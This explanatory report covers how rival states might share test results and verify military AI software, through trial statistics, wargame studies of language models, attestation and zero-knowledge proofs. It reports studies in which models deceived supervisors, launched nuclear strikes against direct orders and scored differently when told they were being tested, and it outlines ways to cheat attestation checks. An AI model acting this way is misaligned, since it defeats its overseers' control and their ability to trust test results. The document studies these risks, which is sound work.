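Suppose an uncrewed boat swerves towards a patrol ship in heavy rain, in waters where about 1 boat in 100 is hostile. A hostile boat would swerve like this in 1 encounter in 10, and the captain assumes that a harmless one would do so in 1 in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, the swerve raises the captain's estimate of the chance that the boat is hostile from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. If the owner has shared test results showing that rain confuses the boat's cameras and causes the same swerve in 1 encounter in 50, the estimate is only about 5 per cent. If the results also show that the fault occurs once in 10,000 encounters in clear weather, a boat that swerves on a clear day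 has about a 91 per cent chance of being hostile.

A dishonest owner could exploit shared test results by inventing a fault. For example, a navy that wanted to harass ships in the rain could first publish false results showing that its boats misbehave in wet weather. The neighbour's best protection is to keep its own count of incidents. Over several hundred wet-weather encounters, a real fault would appear in about one in 50, as often near fishing boats as near warships.

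### Degrees of openness

States could open their testing to each other to varying degrees. The most open form is joint red-teaming, in which specialists from both sides attack a system together to find its faults.

| What the states do | What the other state learns | Main weakness | Use between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish test procedures | Which faults and conditions the owner checks | It sees no results | Partial: some armed forces publish guidance |
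| Adopt common standards | Whether two sets of results are comparable | Nobody checks that the tests followed them | Civilian standards only |
| Exchange test scenarios | How the owner says its system behaved in situations the other state chose | The owner runs the test and reports the score | Proposed |
| Admit observers to trials | What the system did that day | The owner chooses the system and the day | Proposed for AI, done for nuclear tests |
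| Red-team a system together | How the system breaks | Each side keeps the attack methods it learns | Proposed |

Rival states have let each other observe sensitive weapons tests before. In August and September 1988, American and Soviet scientists set up instruments at each other's nuclear test sites and measured one explosion in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan to compare ways of checking a treaty limit of 150 kilotons. The visitors learned the size of each explosion without learning how the bomb worked. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives a similar example from the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors could not tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 by looking, so they used a detector that distinguished the two by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

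Any trained inspector can repeat a neutron count, but Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, stress that nobody has a comparable way to find a harmful tendency in a neural network. Observers could still check visible behaviour, such as whether a system follows its programmed rules on passing distance and lost control links. An owner could cut a boat's control link in front of foreign visitors, who would see whether it stopped.

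Allies have red-teamed AI together, as British and American government institutes did with commercial models in 2024. Joint red-teaming is much riskier between rivals, because a trick that fools one image-recognition system often fools others, and the visiting specialists would leave with methods that might work on weapons they had never seen. Rivals could instead red-team a model that neither has fielded, such as one anybody can download. Each would learn how the other tests without exposing a weapon.

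### The 2024 model practices

The most detailed agreed text on testing military AI is a list of 22 practices that American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed in December 2024. The experts worked in a "track 2" dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between academics and former officials who cannot commit their governments. The work took nearly two years, according to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024).

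*AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation) recommends testing systems in conditions as close as possible to those of real use, and testing them again before they move to a new environment. It says testers should check whether operators can supervise a system under operational conditions. For weapons and critical decision-support systems that include language models, testers should set error limits in advance and check that the system stays within them. Test plans should identify possible catastrophic errors, especially in strategic command and control, and red teams should look for unexpected errors.

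The practices on incidents and confidence-building are the most relevant to misperception. The experts suggest that states consider publishing their criteria for deciding how rigorously to test a system and how severe an accident is. They also suggest common standards for investigating "high consequence incidents", which would settle in advance whether an investigation may cross borders and who may see classified material. In their view, until states have more experience, they should apply the precautionary principle to systems with disputed or unknown effects.

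The clauses are weak. Many only describe steps that governments "should consider", and the one on publishing criteria applies "where possible given national security considerations". The list contains no maximum error rate, no minimum number of trials, and no request that states show rivals their results. Following it would take states only through the first two steps in the table above. No government appears to have adopted it.

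Its main achievement is that Chinese and American experts agreed on common terms for the same problems, which could save time if officials ever negotiate. In other unofficial talks, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have discussed AI and national security since October 2019, according to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. CISS, the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, reports that Chinese and American experts have kept meeting despite the tension between their governments. At the official level, about 60 countries, but not China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" on military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The blueprint sets out principles rather than test methods.

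### What a run of clean trials proves

A state might tell its neighbour that a system passed 1,000 trials without a failure. To interpret this, suppose the system fails with probability *p* in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is

*(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)*

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate *p* is the value at which that record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, that value is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one failure occurs.

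An error rate of 1 in 10,000 is not very safe. In the earlier example of two fleets programmed to shoot second, it gave a 33 per cent chance of a wrongful shot every year. A navy running 20 encounters a day at sea would need more than four years to prove even that rate, and a software update would cast doubt on the earlier trials. Simulators can run 30,000 encounters in an afternoon, but the results depend on how closely the simulator matches conditions at sea. USD(R&E), the Pentagon's research and engineering office, describes comprehensive testing and fixed configurations as unrealistic for AI, and is instead looking for ways to gather evidence at the most useful points of development.

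The rule also assumes the trials are independent. If a boat's software always reacts the same way to the same situation, running ten situations 3,000 times each provides little more evidence than running each once.

The bound applies only to conditions like those in the tests. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes AI models as brittle, meaning that their performance can drop sharply in settings that a person would consider barely different. One example is a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 encounters in tested conditions, but 1 encounter in 100 happens in untested conditions, where it fails 5 per cent of the time. Its overall failure rate is then about 6 in 10,000, six times the rate in tested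 conditions. In a war, the enemy would seek out the untested conditions.

A neighbouring state trying to interpret a military AI system's odd behaviour can learn more from a list of conditions in which the system failed than from a clean test record. Those failures are also the information the system's owner least wants to disclose.

### Language models in simulated crises

A language model can answer thousands of questions in the time a boat takes to complete one trial. Researchers have already used this speed to run the kind of test that states might share, though on commercial models rather than any military's own system.

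*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early example, now mostly of historical interest. It tested five models separately, with each playing all eight nations in a simulated world for 14 turns. On each turn the nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. All five models escalated to some degree, often in sudden jumps. Even without an initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, chose nuclear strikes for about 7 per cent of its actions. Because every nation ran on the same model, the study could not show how two states' different models would affect each other.

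*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 214 national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive. They were also poor at imitating different kinds of people, since describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices.

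In *Nuclear Deployed*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations in which 12 models acted as autonomous agents. Some models took catastrophic actions and deceived their supervisors without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes against a direct order. Stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk. The researchers designed the scenarios to put the models' goals in conflict, so the results show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it would be in ordinary use.

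The 2026 studies add rival models, accidents and real countries. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crisis games as opposing leaders. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could be different. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more escalatory one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act. The side that suffered the accident knew about it, but its opponent saw only the action. Such accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. In two games, GPT-5.2 chose an action short of all-out nuclear war and an accident turned it into all-out war.

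GPT-5.2 escalated much further, and won more often, in games with a deadline. Without one, its median peak was 175 on an escalation scale that ran up to 1,000, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, its median peak was 900, and it won six of eight. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change, and the number of games is small. Claude never reached all-out nuclear war in 14 appearances, but by the same reasoning as for the clean trials, its true rate could be as high as 19 per cent.

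The largest study so far is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Its 151 scenarios cover escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The study put different countries in the decision-maker's position and asked eight American and Chinese models each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, not use. The share averaged 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Some of that gap may be reasonable, because states have different nuclear doctrines.

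The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A state that asked a rival's model each question once would learn very little about it.

### A common test that neither side has to open

Two governments could compare how their models behave in a crisis without giving each other access to them. They would first agree on the answer options, the number of runs and the scoring. No two states have done this, but they could start from the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, whose scenarios, prompts and results are published. The team comes from a Washington think tank and Scale AI, which has also built a command-support model for American forces, so if China took part, it would reasonably insist that its own experts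 write half the scenarios.

The two sides could each rehearse the same test on a model that anyone can download. If they got different results, they would know that the method was at fault and could fix it before testing anything secret.

For the real test, each state would write new scenarios and deposit a hash of them, so that it could not change them later undetected. The states would exchange scenarios at an agreed hour, and each would run the full set on its own computers within a day. Each would then deposit a hash of its results before seeing the other's. They would then exchange summary figures, such as how often the model recommended a nuclear threat, how often repeated runs disagreed, and how much a deadline changed the answers. The new scenarios and short time limit would make it hard to train a model to pass.

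The language of the test can also affect the results. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models whether to launch a nuclear strike on an opponent that could not retaliate. When the strike was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In a further experiment, an English prompt led to launches 93 per cent of the time when it included an instruction to reason in English, and 37 per cent of the time when the instruction was to reason in Japanese. Five of the models launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent did not test Chinese, and Jensen and colleagues used only English, so a joint American and Chinese test would have to run every scenario in both languages to find out whether the results differ.

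Even summary figures could be dangerous to share. In Payne's games without a deadline, opponents exploited GPT-5.2's restraint. A government that learned its rival's advisory software almost never recommends escalation might push harder in a crisis. The states might therefore share figures on how consistent their models are, but not on how aggressive they are. Those figures would still show whether unstable software could explain a sudden change in a rival's behaviour.

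A government could also cheat by testing a less aggressive model than the one it deploys. Only proof of what software a machine is running could rule this out.

### Why test scenarios may not predict behaviour in the field

A model may behave differently when it has signs that it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompts varied the chance of success, domestic support, economic cost, and civilian and military casualties. Half of them also included a sentence stating that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. With that sentence, the average score fell from about 21 to 7, and every model's score dropped.

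The extra sentence also changed which factor affected the answers most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12. This happened mainly because the chance of success had less effect, not because civilian casualties had more. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. But a state that wanted a good score in a shared test could add such a sentence to its system's instructions and remove it afterwards.

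Removing every hint of a test may be impossible. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that many dangerous behaviours can occur only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in real life. A model could reasonably suspect that any such task is a test, especially one that asks about launching nuclear weapons.

Testing a new model on real past requests can make it less likely to recognise that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this at OpenAI with anonymised ChatGPT conversations, which new models recognised as tests far less often than they recognised conventional ones. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed substantially after release, the method correctly predicted a rise or fall 92 per cent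 of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a conventional test on the categories where both were available. However, it underestimated the frequency of one fault by a factor of 21. An army could test a model on its own staff's past queries, but it would never show them to a rival. For a shared test, the closest substitute might be messages from old crises that both governments have declassified.

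Tests of a model alone also leave out the people who use it. Military evaluations of language models still rely mainly on measures of tactical success, according to *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for military decision-making. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*, argue for testing centred on the human user. In the Chinese ship incident, for example, a test of the chatbot alone might have revealed that it misread cargo lists, but not that commanders would trust its answer once it was formatted as an intelligence report.

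### Does testing help the enemy?

The main objection to shared testing is that it improves a rival's weapons by revealing faults that engineers can repair. If American specialists helped China discover that a targeting system fails in dust, Chinese engineers would fix the fault, and the system would kill more reliably in a war. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it would gain more than most states from the test methods of a country with recent combat experience.

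Supporters of shared testing usually cite nuclear history. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when the United States has helped other nuclear powers keep their weapons safe. In 1962 an American defence official, John McNaughton, publicly described the coded locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation, partly so that the Soviet Union would adopt them. After the Soviet collapse, the United States paid for secure containers and railway wagons to protect Russian warheads. Washington judged that it was safer if its main enemy kept control of its own weapons.

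But the United States declined to give China the lock technology in the 1990s. After 2001 it helped Pakistan guard its nuclear sites but did not hand over its own locks, partly because they would have revealed too much about American warheads. Ding argues that the technology itself helps explain the difference. A simple idea can spread through a speech, whereas sharing a complex device requires engineers from both countries to work closely together, which risks leaking secrets.

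This distinction applies well to AI testing. The advice to ask a model each question five times and shuffle the answer options is easy to understand, and Jensen and colleagues have already published it. Teaching a rival to diagnose a faulty targeting system would take months of close work.

The nuclear analogy has a serious weakness, though, because a lock on a warhead doesn't make the explosion larger, while software that stops mistaking airliners for fighters also becomes better at finding fighters. Making military AI safer often makes it more effective too. Shared testing is easiest to defend where safety can be improved without improving effectiveness, as in tests of what a drone does after losing contact or whether a decision-support system recommends nuclear threats. Results on target recognition and detection range should stay secret.

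Even tests limited to safety could add to the moral hazard Lin-Greenberg describes, because a government that trusts its drones to operate safely may send more of them into disputed areas.

### The pressure to field AI quickly

Governments can share test results only if they take the time to test. The Pentagon's January 2026 acceleration strategy prioritizes speed. It calls for the newest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, and it lists testing and certification among the obstacles officials should remove. It also states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully behave as its developers intend. In May 2025, Hegseth had already cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half, to 46 people.

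Thirty days is easily enough time to run 30,000 trials of a language model answering written questions, at one every 86 seconds. It is too short to test the model in realistic exercises with the officers who will use it and then correct what went wrong. A strategy that replaces models so often also makes any result shared with a rival go out of date sooner, and the result might describe a version no longer in use when a crisis begins.

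The case for moving quickly on military AI rests partly on fear of what rivals are building. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that policymakers who cannot judge how effective AI weapons will be tend to overestimate them to avoid investing too little, and that rivals respond in kind. Credible test results could weaken this cycle if they showed that the other side's systems were less capable than feared. But governments have little reason to publish such results, because a reputation for powerful AI may deter an attack.

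## Proving which software a system runs

A navy could show foreign observers that one of its uncrewed boats stops when it loses its control link, then load software the next day that makes the boat continue its mission. The observers' notes would then describe software the boat no longer runs. Published rules of behaviour can become outdated in the same way. During an incident, a neighbouring state needs evidence of which software the boat is running then.

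### Attestation step by step

Attestation can provide evidence of which software a system runs. In the factory, the chip maker puts a secret key into a protected part of the chip, where software can use the key to sign messages but cannot read it. The maker also signs a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.

When the machine starts, a small program fixed permanently in the chip hashes the next piece of software before running it. That piece hashes the one after it, and so on through the operating system to the AI model. The chip combines the hashes into one running value, and the final value serves as the system's fingerprint. Software can add to the running value but cannot reset it without restarting the machine, so a program that loads late cannot erase the record of what loaded before it.

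The checker then sends a fresh random number. The chip signs the random number and the fingerprint together and sends back the result. The checker confirms that the certificate and signature are genuine, that the random number is the one it just sent, and that the fingerprint matches the one the two states agreed on. Without the random number, a dishonest owner could record one good answer and replay it for years.

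A mismatch shows only that the software is different. Fixing a fault in the radio software changes the fingerprint, and so does removing a rule against firing first. The two states would therefore need a procedure for updates, such as registering each new version's fingerprint and a summary of its tests before installing it.

The states would also have to decide which files the security chip measures. If the firing rule is in a mission file that the chip does not hash, a boat could pass the check with the rule switched off. Hashing the whole mission file would change the fingerprint with every voyage. Security chips usually keep several running hashes, so one could cover the rules of behaviour and leave out the route.

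Cloud companies already use attestation to assure customers that a server is running the expected software before they send it confidential data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes attestation on Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre AI chip that has keys fused in at manufacture, checks that its firmware is signed, and issues signed reports. A related feature, Confidential Computing, could let a state run secret test questions on a rival's secret model and reveal only whether the model passed. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this type of confidential testing with the AI company Anthropic (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*), but no two rival states are known to have tried it.

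### Cheating an attestation check

Commercial attestation mainly protects a customer from a careless or dishonest cloud company. But between states, the party with the strongest reason to cheat owns the chip and can study it in a laboratory for months. Baker and colleagues call the record of such security features mixed at best. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own features and those of its competitor AMD in 2024. Phones have become much harder to break into over the same decade, so such weaknesses are not inevitable. But Ansari warns that security shown in data centres may not carry over to small embedded chips, the type that many drones use.

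A state might be able to cheat without breaking the chip. A boat running forbidden software could forward the checker's random number by radio to an identical boat running the approved version, then send back that boat's signed answer. Timing the reply helps if the second boat is far away. Radio signals travel about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the round trip to a boat 1,500 kilometres away would add at least 10 milliseconds. If the second boat were three kilometres away, the round trip would add only 0.02 milliseconds, less than the normal variation in how long a chip takes to sign.

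The owner could also install two computers, one that runs the approved software and responds to the checker and another that steers the boat. No signature would reveal this, so an inspector would have to trace the wiring. The chip measures software as it loads, so an attacker who alters a program in memory afterwards may leave the fingerprint unchanged.

### Hardware that enforces a rule

Ordinary attestation shows which software is running but doesn't restrict what the owner can run. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose hardware that could also refuse to run software that breaks an agreed rule. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the report. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would seal an AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor". All data entering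 or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could sign claims about what the chip had done or block work that broke a rule, such as running a model without certain safeguards.

If sensors in the enclosure detected tampering, the device would erase its secret keys and could no longer sign anything. The designers could also have it blow tiny fuses that destroy the AI chip. The processor could require an update every three months and stop the chip if none was installed. The owner alone or a group of states could control the rules.

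A flexHEG needs a processor fast enough to examine the AI chip's data, protection against attacks that get through the enclosure, and a reliable clock, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. In April 2026 Ansari classed flexHEG as a plausible idea without a working prototype. He cites an estimate that such on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

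### What the flexHEG papers say about drones

Most of the flexHEG proposal concerns data centres, and Petrie and colleagues present its use in military systems such as drones as more speculative. A flexHEG in a drone could confirm which limits on behaviour the software contained, but they say it would be very difficult to ensure that nobody could swap out the chip during a conflict.

The same project's third paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), suggests that states might prove that their drones require a human in the loop or respect certain laws of war. Aarne and Petrie think this could be particularly important for avoiding accidental escalation in which no person was involved. But they call enforcing such rules inside military systems "still quite speculative" and leave its main problems open. Nobody knows how to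 turn most arms-control promises into rules that a chip can check. Human judgement, for example, is as hard for a chip to check as for a log to record. It is also unclear how foreign inspectors could confirm that a flexHEG really controlled the drone without learning too much about the rest of it.

The swapping problem may matter less for misperception than for arms control. A drone that runs the promised software only until war begins is still useful, since the aim is to avoid starting the war by mistake. But a government expecting war would swap the software during the crisis. Aarne and Petrie note that a state could stop verification at any moment, but that verification might still last if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind.

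FlexHEG fits military data centres better. Such a centre could be cut off from the internet and release only short signed statements. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a state whose AI tried to cheat its safety tests. The government might want to warn other states, but rivals could suspect a trick to slow them down. Verified records would make the warning credible.

### Proofs that do not depend on a trusted chip

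Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact without revealing the data behind it, could also show that a particular secret model gave a particular answer. The checker would not have to trust the chip, its maker or its owner, because the proof depends on mathematics.

These proofs work because checking a calculation can take far less effort than repeating it. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a state claims that table A times table B equals table C, and each has 4,096 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a shortcut. The checker picks a random column of numbers, *r*, and tests whether

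*A × (B × r) = C × r*

This takes about 50 million multiplications. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime of about two billion and *r* is chosen at random from all the possible values, a wrong C has at most a one in two billion chance of passing the test.

Freivalds' checker sees all three tables. In modern systems, the owner instead publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's numbers without revealing them. The owner's computer then produces a proof that the whole calculation used those numbers. Random challenges computed by hashing the proof so far replace the live checker, so anyone can check the result later. Extra random values mixed into the proof hide the model.

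The largest model that anyone is known to have handled in this way is Llama 4 Maverick. It has 400 billion parameters, the numbers set in training, but only about 17 billion are active for each token, or piece of a word. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes the system, which Anthropic released as a prototype in November. On one H100 GPU, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 seconds. Making the proofs takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times in the heaviest test.

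FlashProve is much faster than an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). But FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens, a page or two of text, and works only with models that activate part of their network at a time. The time it takes to produce a proof might also reveal information about the model.

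Proof systems also need exact whole-number arithmetic, whereas ordinary AI software rounds its numbers in ways that can vary between machines. *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* (Ticong) reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary software matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. A state would have to field the whole-number version, or its proofs would describe a model it was not using.

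Solberg's *Sable* (2026) handles longer texts on a smaller model. His system proved 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of 6.4 cents. The proof covers the entire reply, including any random choices of words. It is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model. The whole-number version of the model chose the same next token as the original only 86.3 per cent of the time.

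Other researchers are working on proofs about how a model was trained. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports results for models of up to 13 billion parameters, the largest of which took 130.6 seconds for a 512-token challenge. Commercial use has barely begun. *Beyond Training* (2026), written before FlashProve appeared, found that none of the four vendors it examined sold proofs of this type. The start-up Attestable has raised $20 million to develop them, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labels its benchmarks alpha results.

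This overhead would be manageable for some decision-support systems. At FlashProve's speed, an intelligence office could prove 1,000 requests of 1,024 tokens in about 2.6 hours on one H100. Proving what a drone runs is much harder. If its computer were fully occupied analysing 30 camera frames a second and the overhead were also 72 times, proving the analysis of one frame would occupy the whole computer for 2.4 seconds. The owner would probably have to prove the analysis from only a few important moments afterwards, on the ground, using logged sensor data.

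A valid proof also does not verify the model's input. In the case of the Chinese ship, it could have confirmed which model misidentified the cargo, but it would not have corrected the error. A proof would not show that commanders used the model either, since they could run it for inspectors and take advice from another.

### Six layers built for data centres

Baker and colleagues combine several methods into six layers of verification, each meant to catch violations largely independently of the others. They designed the layers for AI projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months, and say smaller uses are mostly outside their scope. They think chip features and network taps might still work for small deployments of the most advanced models, but power readings and staff reports probably would not. The last column of the table applies this reasoning to weapons.

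| Layer | How it works in a data centre | Use on a drone or boat |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record and sign which code and data they ran | Possible if the weapon has a suitable chip that nobody has replaced |
| Network taps | Devices copy traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | Limited, since one small computer has little such traffic; a flexHEG could do a similar job |
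| Physical sensors | Power use and heat reveal undeclared computing | Very little, since the computing is too small to stand out |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Weak for one boat, better for a whole fleet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Weak for one boat, better for a whole fleet |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking reveal hidden projects | Useful, especially if a weapon is captured |

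Staff are a better source on a fleet's software than on a single boat's, because hundreds of people may have to write, test and train with a secret version for a whole navy, while one or two technicians can load different software on a boat. But an engineer who told a foreign government about a weapon would risk a treason charge. Captured weapons can be more informative. In 2025 Ukrainian specialists reported finding an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer sold for robots, in a Russian attack drone.

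The Jetson also shows why data-centre verification has limited reach. Baker and colleagues consider a limit on specialising advanced models for military purposes, which inspectors might check by looking for weapons data in the training material. They acknowledge that small models may often be enough for narrow military tasks. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a later survey of ways to enforce AI treaties, covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics chips or ordinary processors. Under a treaty that followed this approach, inspectors could count the chips that trained a military's largest models but miss the computers that guide its drones.

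The layers are more relevant to the software behind the weapons, because large command and intelligence models run in data centres, where taps and sensors are practical. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips without relying on processors that both sides would have to trust. This would help rivals that distrust each other's chip makers. But much of the equipment such schemes need does not exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the technical layers until there is substantial progress.

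### The comparison with nuclear inspection

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace that separates permitted computing from prohibited computing. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can settle some questions by measurement. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons typically use about 90 per cent, and a competent laboratory from any country should get the same reading.

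Fujimoto and Benz find nothing in AI comparable to a neutron count. Researchers who try to explain the inner workings of neural networks have not yet produced evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Fujimoto and Benz therefore argue that if states put models like those in the wargame experiments into military service today, nobody could realistically enforce an arms-control agreement, because there is no way to verify that a model will not escalate.

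Some see a close parallel to military AI in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which still has no formal verification system. Governments and private companies around the world do research in both biology and AI, and much of it has both peaceful and military uses. Software is even easier to hide than biological research. Nuclear arms control has also weakened, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

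Nobody can verify how a model will behave in every crisis, as Fujimoto and Benz point out, but nuclear inspectors never verified behaviour either. The neutron detector they used to distinguish banned Soviet missiles from permitted ones could not show whether Moscow would fire them. In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries, a promise about software that neither side could verify. Each could restore the targets within minutes. China and the United States made a similar pledge in 1998.

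Attestation can show which software a system is running, and any two honest checkers would get the same result. This is less useful than verifying that a missile has been destroyed, because a state may need months or years to replace a missile but can restore its old software after the inspector leaves. Approved software can also behave badly. If a boat running the agreed version fires on a patrol ship, a perfect attestation shows that the owner kept its promise about the software. That could support a claim that the shot was an accident, particularly if earlier tests had revealed the fault, but it could not have prevented the shot.

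Fujimoto and Benz suggest studying whether the risks of military AI rise with the computing power behind it. If they do, states could limit and monitor computing power. The risks may rise this way for large planning models, but the approach looks less promising for weapons, since a drone can select targets with a small, cheap computer.

### Units that nobody declared

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, few enough to count. Ukraine alone produced more than two million drones in 2024. A state could offer a small fleet for attestation, hide thousands of other drones, and use those to cheat.

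Two states could avoid counting every drone by agreeing that only attested craft may operate in a strait or border zone. A neighbour would then need to check only the craft it met there. If a craft did not respond to a check, that would not prove it was hostile, but the neighbour would have a clear reason to complain. If the owner did not want to reveal a boat's position, the check would have to take place at short range or in port.

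### The fear of a hidden off switch

Governments don't want weapons that an enemy can turn off. This fear is reasonable for the flexHEG design, because a device that stops without regular updates can be disabled by whoever controls them. Ansari rates remote disabling as politically speculative for this reason. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and the company denied that its chips had any "kill switches". Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards.

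A foreign-made security chip could also leak information. In the late 1970s Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, studied sensors that the Soviet Union might have placed in American missile silos to check compliance with a treaty. He found that the codes proving the sensors' messages were genuine could secretly carry extra data, perhaps enough to show which silos held missiles. Similarly, a rival's chip in a drone could hide the drone's position in the digital signatures the chip produces. The drone's owner can reduce this risk by reading every message before sending it and by using a signature method that leaves the chip no random choices, provided the owner can check that the chip follows the method.

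### Joint chips and random inspection

Aarne and Petrie propose several ways for distrustful states to share security hardware. The states could design it together and make each side justify every choice, which would make a hidden weakness harder to insert. If they could not cooperate that closely, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock unless both processors gave the same output. Each side could also make one of two nested enclosures. Aarne and Petrie estimate that doubling the parts might raise the cost of the security hardware from, say, 5 per cent of the AI chip's price to 10 per cent.

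The paired design has a serious flaw for weapons. It stops either processor from approving forbidden work alone, but either one can lock the device by giving a wrong answer. An enemy with a backdoor in its own processor could therefore disable every drone. A safer version would only withhold the signed statement when the processors disagreed and let the drone keep flying. This gives up enforcement, but the neighbour would still learn that something was wrong.

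States would also have to monitor chip factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest stationing representatives of each bloc there, sending chips to randomly chosen test sites, and examining about one finished device in 1,000 in great detail. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only about a 10 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 100.

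Random inspection of boats in service has the same weakness against small-scale cheating. If 20 boats in a hypothetical fleet of 400 run forbidden software and inspectors check 40 at random, they have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only two boats run it, which is enough to cause an incident, the chance falls to 19 per cent.

The owner might also reload the approved software before the inspectors arrive. Some security chips help detect this by including a count of restarts in every signed report. If the count was 412 in January and 430 in March, the owner would have to account for 18 restarts with log entries. Ansari argues that hardware for checking agreements should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, because no chip can be completely secure against a state.

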